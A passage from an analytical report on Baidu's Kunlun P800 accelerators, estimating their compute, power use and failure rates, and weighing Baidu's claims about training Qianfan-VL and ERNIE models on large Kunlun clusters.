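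ChinaTalk's estimate is lower still. It counts about 200,000 Kunlun chips as 25,800 H100-equivalents, which would make Baidu's 30,000 chips equivalent to only about 3,900 H100s. That is probably too low for the P800. The implied speed per chip is almost exactly double the previous Kunlun generation's 128 teraFLOP/s, so ChinaTalk seems to have applied the older chip's rating to all of them.

Engineers have spent many years tuning software for Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable", and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. Poor software can also limit good Western hardware. AMD's MI300X has a higher peak speed than Nvidia's H100, but the research firm SemiAnalysis judged it less useful for large-scale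 training.

A cluster that needs three chips to do the work of one has three times as many chips that can fail. The P800's actual failure rate is unknown. As an illustration, if each chip failed once in five years on average, Baidu's cluster would have about 16 failures a day, compared with about six for 10,500 H100s and about one for DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s. After a failure in a large training run, engineers usually have to replace or bypass the chip and restart from the last saved copy of the model.

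**Power.** Baidu's cluster would draw roughly 22 megawatts if the P800 is about as efficient as Huawei's chips, which is a small load for a modern data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Ascend 910B and 910C chips and has about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts each. The figure was 1.4 kilowatts at Colossus 1 in early 2025 and is 0.85 at Colossus 2. The Huawei ratio is partly an assumption, because Epoch AI infers computing power from a site's power supply and the efficiency of its chips. The extra electricity would be a much bigger burden for a cluster the size of Colossus 2, which would need about 3,100 megawatts at Huawei's ratio instead of its present 1,246.

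The table includes both training clusters and whole sites, and a site can divide its chips among many users. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, a data centre isn't necessarily devoted to one training run. The Western figures may therefore overstate the largest single job as well. However, xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 of Colossus 1's chips in February 2025.

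Li's claim about DeepSeek could be true even if Baidu fell well short of that standard. About 5,900 P800s match the peak speed of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s. At 30% utilisation, they would train V3 in about two months, close to the time DeepSeek took, and leave four-fifths of the cluster free.

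## What has been trained on P800 chips?

The largest training run that Baidu has documented on P800s used a little over 5,000 chips, about a sixth of the 30,000 that Li announced. The run produced Qianfan-VL, a family of models that read images and text, which Baidu built on other developers' pretrained models. Baidu probably trained its flagship models ERNIE 4.5 and 5.0 on Nvidia chips, but in May 2026 it said that it had trained a version of ERNIE 5.1 on a Kunlun cluster. Baidu doesn't appear to have named any model that it trained on all 30,000 chips at once.

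### ERNIE 4.5

Baidu launched ERNIE 4.5 in March 2025 and made the weights public that summer. TechNode's *Baidu open sources ERNIE 4.5 series models including multimodal MoE architecture* (2025) lists ten models, the largest with 424 billion parameters, and gives Baidu's figure of up to 47% for utilisation in training.

Baidu's instructions for training the 300-billion-parameter version, *ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B Pre-Training* (available in a mirrored copy of its code repository), require at least 96 Nvidia H800 GPUs (graphics processors) and include a script for a run on 2,016 GPUs. Baidu doesn't say in them what hardware it used itself, but 2,016 is an odd number to pick for an example, so the script probably comes from Baidu's own run. The timing also suggests this, because Baidu's first 10,000-chip Kunlun cluster started up only a month before the model came out. If so, the 47% was achieved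 on Nvidia hardware and can't be used to judge the P800.

Baidu adapted ERNIE 4.5 to the P800 for fine-tuning. According to Baidu's quick-start guide for the chip, fine-tuning the 300-billion-parameter model takes at least 112 P800s with 96 gigabytes of memory each. LoRA, a method that trains only a small add-on to the model, takes 16.

These numbers make Kunlunxin's February claim about DeepSeek more believable. The 112 chips have about 36 gigabytes of memory per billion parameters. Kunlunxin said 256 chips were enough for a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which works out to about 37 gigabytes per billion.

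### A 32,000-chip cluster

On 29 August 2025, Du Hai, who runs the hybrid-cloud division of Baidu's cloud business, described a cluster of 32,000 Kunlun chips. Baidu Intelligent Cloud Tech Hub's *How Baidu Built a 32,000‑Card AI Super‑Compute Cluster* reports that construction took 90 days, reaching full production took four months, and effective training time was 98%.

Some of the account's other figures are garbled. It gives the cluster's speed as "over 10 P FLOPS", which 29 P800s could reach. The peak for 32,000 P800s is about 11 exaFLOP/s, roughly a thousand times higher, so the unit is probably wrong. The account also mentions both an "over 50% MFU improvement" and an MFU "exceeding 50%". These claims are very different, since going from 20% utilisation to 30% is already a 50% improvement. The improvement claim seems likelier, because 50% utilisation would beat the figure Baidu gave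 for ERNIE 4.5.

This was probably the cluster that Li announced in April. ifeng's *百度昆仑芯M100首次展出* (2026) reports that Baidu switched on a cluster of 32,000 P800s in April 2025, so it treats the two as the same cluster. Longport's *Kunlun Xin is sprinting for a Hong Kong IPO* cites Kunlunxin's own disclosures for a single domestic cluster of 32,000 chips, and a company preparing to sell shares would be unlikely to leave out a second one. Li may have rounded down. But a hybrid-cloud division builds systems that combine a customer's own data centre with rented computing, so Du could have been describing a customer's cluster. The account of Du's talk doesn't mention the April announcement or any model trained on the cluster.

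### Qianfan-VL

The best evidence that P800s can do large-scale training is a September 2025 paper, *Qianfan-VL* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues), which reports training models with 3 billion, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters entirely on P800s. Dong, Zheng and colleagues all work at or with Baidu's cloud business, whose head, Dou Shen, is listed as a contributor.

They didn't train the models from scratch. The two larger ones start from the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1, and the smallest starts from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. All three use an existing vision encoder, InternViT, to turn images into a form that the language model can process. Training then had four stages:

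1. On 100 billion tokens of captioned images and simple questions about images, the team trained only the adapter, a small network that connects the vision encoder to the language model.
2. On 2.66 trillion tokens of general data, mostly captions and text recognition, it trained every parameter.
3. On 0.32 trillion tokens, it concentrated on business uses such as reading contracts and invoices, along with mathematics.
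4. On 1 billion tokens, it taught the models to follow instructions.

The rule of thumb for training compute gives an estimate for the 70-billion-parameter model, assuming that it went through all the data. Leaving out the first stage, which would add only about 2%:

6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 2.98 × 10¹² ≈ 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is a little over a third of what DeepSeek needed for V3. At 30% utilisation, 5,000 P800s would take about four weeks.

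The model started from Llama's weights, so much of its knowledge comes from Meta's training. This matters more for judging the model than for judging the chips, because each training step involves the same arithmetic whether the weights are new or borrowed, and 3 trillion tokens is far more than an ordinary fine-tuning job uses. The results also suggest that the chips computed accurately. On MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, the largest model scored 78.6%, against 73.9% for Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. It trailed Qwen on MMMU, a test of broad knowledge, by 58.3% to 65.8%, which the team attributes to gaps in the training data.

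A bigger limitation is that Llama and Qwen2.5 are dense models. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts models put a heavier and less regular load on the network. Training Qianfan-VL therefore didn't test the part of DeepSeek-style training that strains a cluster's links most.

### How 5,000 chips share one job

Dong and colleagues divided the work in three ways at once.

In **data parallelism**, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and trains on a different batch of text. After every step, the groups must combine their corrections so that the copies stay identical. The team says it cut this communication by 60%.

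**Tensor parallelism** splits each layer of the model across multiple chips. The chips have to exchange results within every layer, so the team split each layer only across the chips in one machine, where the links are fastest.

**Pipeline parallelism** puts different layers on different groups of machines. The 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, so four groups could take 20 each. The later groups are idle at the start of a training step, and the earlier ones are idle at the end. The team kept this idle time, called the "bubble", below 5% by having each group alternate between making predictions for one small batch and working out corrections for another.

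All three methods create traffic between chips. On an ordinary GPU, according to the paper, communication and matrix multiplication compete for the same resources, as they did on DeepSeek's H800s. The P800 has physically separate units for the two tasks, so a chip can receive data without slowing its arithmetic.

The software takes advantage of this by cutting large transfers into blocks. Suppose a chip needs 4 milliseconds to collect a matrix from its neighbours and 6 milliseconds to multiply it. Doing one after the other takes 10 milliseconds. If the chip starts multiplying when the first block arrives, the whole operation takes little more than 6. The team reports a 40% time saving for large operations. The saving across the whole training run is smaller, since other operations have less communication to overlap with computation.

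### What 90% scaling efficiency means

The paper's headline result for the hardware is a scaling efficiency of more than 90% on over 5,000 chips. To calculate scaling efficiency, engineers compare a large number of chips, N, with a smaller number, n:

scaling efficiency = speed on N chips ÷ (N/n × speed on n chips)

If 500 chips process a million tokens a second, 5,000 chips should ideally process 10 million. At 90% efficiency they process 9 million.

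The paper's hardware section gives no value for n. Keeping 90% of the speed per chip is much more impressive when starting from one machine than from 2,000 chips, because a group of 2,000 is already slowed by most of the network's delays.

The paper gives no utilisation figure either, and a cluster can scale efficiently even when its chips run far below their peak. If each P800 reaches 20% of its peak in the small group, 90% scaling efficiency leaves it at 18% in the large one. Another cluster could start at 45% and scale at 80%, and each of its chips would still reach 36% of peak, twice the share. So the paper is good evidence that thousands of P800s can work on one job, but it doesn't show how much useful computing they deliver.

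### November 2025: 5,000 chips, then 10,000

On 13 November 2025, Dou Shen told the Baidu World conference that a cluster of 5,000 P800s had trained a multimodal model (one that handles more than text). The model was almost certainly Qianfan-VL. Baidu was expanding the cluster to more than 10,000 chips to train larger models, according to *Baidu to Launch Next-Gen AI Chip Next Year, Plans More Powerful M300* (Liu, 2025).

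Baidu had switched on 10,000 P800s in February and 30,000 in April, yet in November it was still working towards 10,000. The most likely explanation is that Dou Shen was counting the chips assigned to one training job, while Li had counted all the chips in the installation. If so, seven months after the April announcement, Baidu's largest known run had used about a sixth of the cluster's capacity, and its next goal was to use about a third.

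Some of the other chips were probably doing inference. Dou Shen said that P800s already handled the vast majority of Baidu's own inference, and NetEase reported much the same for its own large models. Inference is easier for a new chip than training, because one eight-chip machine can hold a large model and serve users without waiting for thousands of other chips, and a failure affects only that machine.

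Supporting other companies' models is also easier. When the Chinese developer Zhipu released GLM-5, Baidu's engineers had it running on P800s the same day, according to Baidu Intelligent Cloud Tech Hub's *Deploying GLM-5 on Baidu Kunlun P800 XPU with vLLM‑Kunlun Plugin*. The market-research firm IDC estimates that Kunlunxin shipped about 116,000 accelerators in 2025, ifeng reports, so a 10,000-chip training run would use less than a tenth of that year's shipments.

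### ERNIE 5.0

ERNIE 5.0 is much larger than any model Baidu has documented training on P800s. It has about 2.4 trillion parameters, with less than 3% active at a time, according to The Decoder's *Baidu's Ernie 5.0 tops all Chinese AI models in LMArena*. Baidu trained it from scratch on text, images, video and audio.

*ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (Baidu's ERNIE Team, 2026) doesn't name the chips, but several details suggest that they came from Nvidia. The team placed parts of the system on separate "GPU nodes". It managed memory with a feature of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and moved data between machines with DeepEP, a communication library from DeepSeek. It also built on the infrastructure for ERNIE 4.5, which suggests that it used H800s again. The report's infrastructure section doesn't mention Kunlun.

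This evidence isn't conclusive, because NetEase described Kunlun's software as compatible with CUDA, and engineers sometimes call any accelerator a GPU. But Baidu's own instructions for the P800 call it an "XPU", and the Qianfan-VL team announced its use of Kunlun chips in the first paragraph of its paper. If Baidu had also trained a model of 2.4 trillion parameters on Kunlun chips, it would have had good reason to announce that too. It very probably used Nvidia chips for most or all of the training.

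### ERNIE 5.1

Baidu made its strongest claim for the P800 at its Create conference in May 2026, a few days after it released ERNIE 5.1. Coinlive, citing the Chinese financial news service Jin10, reported Dou Shen as saying that a "fully domestic" Kunlun cluster had completed training for "the important version" of the model. The cluster had an effective training time of 97%, and clusters of 10,000 chips had a scaling efficiency above 85%. (Since the P800's die and memory appear to be Korean, "fully domestic" may just mean that every accelerator was a Chinese design.)

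Huanqiu's report on the same conference, *Create2026百度AI开发者大会*, makes a weaker claim, that the cluster supported the research and development of the ERNIE 5.1 series. That support could be anything from the main training run to small experiments. Neither report specifies what the "important version" was or how many chips were used for it.

ERNIE 5.1 wasn't a new model trained from scratch. During the training of ERNIE 5.0, the ERNIE Team had also trained smaller models contained within it, by repeatedly switching off some of its layers and experts. It found that a sub-model with 35.8% of the parameters, and 53.7% of the active ones, performed almost as well as the full model. CnTechPost's *Baidu releases Ernie 5.1 with pre-training cost at only 6% of industry* (2026) reports that Baidu extracted ERNIE 5.1 from ERNIE 5.0 in this way, with a third of the parameters. Baidu put the pre-training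 cost at 6% of that of similar-sized models. (Pre-training is the first and usually the longest phase of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.)

That leaves little pre-training for a Kunlun cluster to have done. A third of ERNIE 5.0 would be about 800 billion parameters, with somewhat under 40 billion active if the proportions match the sub-model in the report, which is about the size of DeepSeek's V3. Six per cent of V3's training compute is 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which 10,000 P800s would finish in about two days at 30% utilisation. This estimate could easily be too low by a factor of two or three, because newer models are trained on more data than V3 was. Even then, it would be less than half the estimate for the largest Qianfan-VL model.

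The cluster may have done more of the later training. The Decoder's *Baidu's Ernie 5.1 cuts 94 percent of pre-training costs* describes a four-stage process that used specialised models for code, logic and agent tasks. Baidu's later training includes reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. For ERNIE 5.0, the ERNIE Team found that producing the answers took more than 90% of the time. Producing answers is inference, which P800s were already doing for Baidu every day.

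Dou Shen's words could also mean that Baidu trained a separate version of ERNIE 5.1 from scratch on Kunlun chips. That would be a much bigger achievement, but outsiders could recognise it only if Baidu published the number of chips, the amount of data and the starting weights.

### Comparing the performance claims

Baidu and the press have now given four sets of figures for how well large Kunlun clusters work:

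| Date of claim | What it describes | Effective training time | Scaling efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 32,000-chip cluster (Du Hai) | 98% | not given |
| September 2025 | Qianfan-VL, over 5,000 chips | not given | over 90% |
| December 2025 | 30,000-chip cluster (GMT Eight, no source given) | 99.5% | over 96% |
| May 2026 | Kunlun cluster for ERNIE 5.1; scaling at 10,000 chips | 97% | over 85% |

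People at Baidu report scaling efficiency of over 90% at 5,000 chips and over 85% at 10,000. These figures are consistent with each other, since efficiency normally falls as a job spreads over more chips. GMT Eight's figure of 96% doesn't fit this pattern, unless it comes from a smaller test or was measured relative to a group of chips that was already large.

Its 99.5% for effective training time also looks doubtful, at least for a single job. If each chip fails once every five years on average, the cluster would have about 16 failures a day and less than half a minute to recover from each. The May 2026 figure of 97% is easier to believe. With the same failure rate, a 10,000-chip job would lose 43 minutes a day to five or six failures, or about eight minutes for each. The real failure rate could be lower, and a cluster running many separate jobs would also lose less training time, because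 each failure would stop only one of them.

### ERNIE 5.5

Baidu's newest model is close to what Li described in April 2025. ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026) reports that ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, released on 6 November 2026, is a mixture-of-experts model with 280 billion parameters, 14 billion of them active. Baidu trained it on 33.5 trillion tokens, partly at 8-bit precision. The rule of thumb gives about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, slightly less than for DeepSeek's V3.

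At 30% utilisation, 10,000 P800s could do that in about a month, and 30,000 in ten or eleven days. ifeng lists 8-bit arithmetic among the P800's features, so the precision wouldn't rule the chip out. ChinaTechNews describes the model's design and training methods in some detail, but it doesn't say which chips Baidu used.
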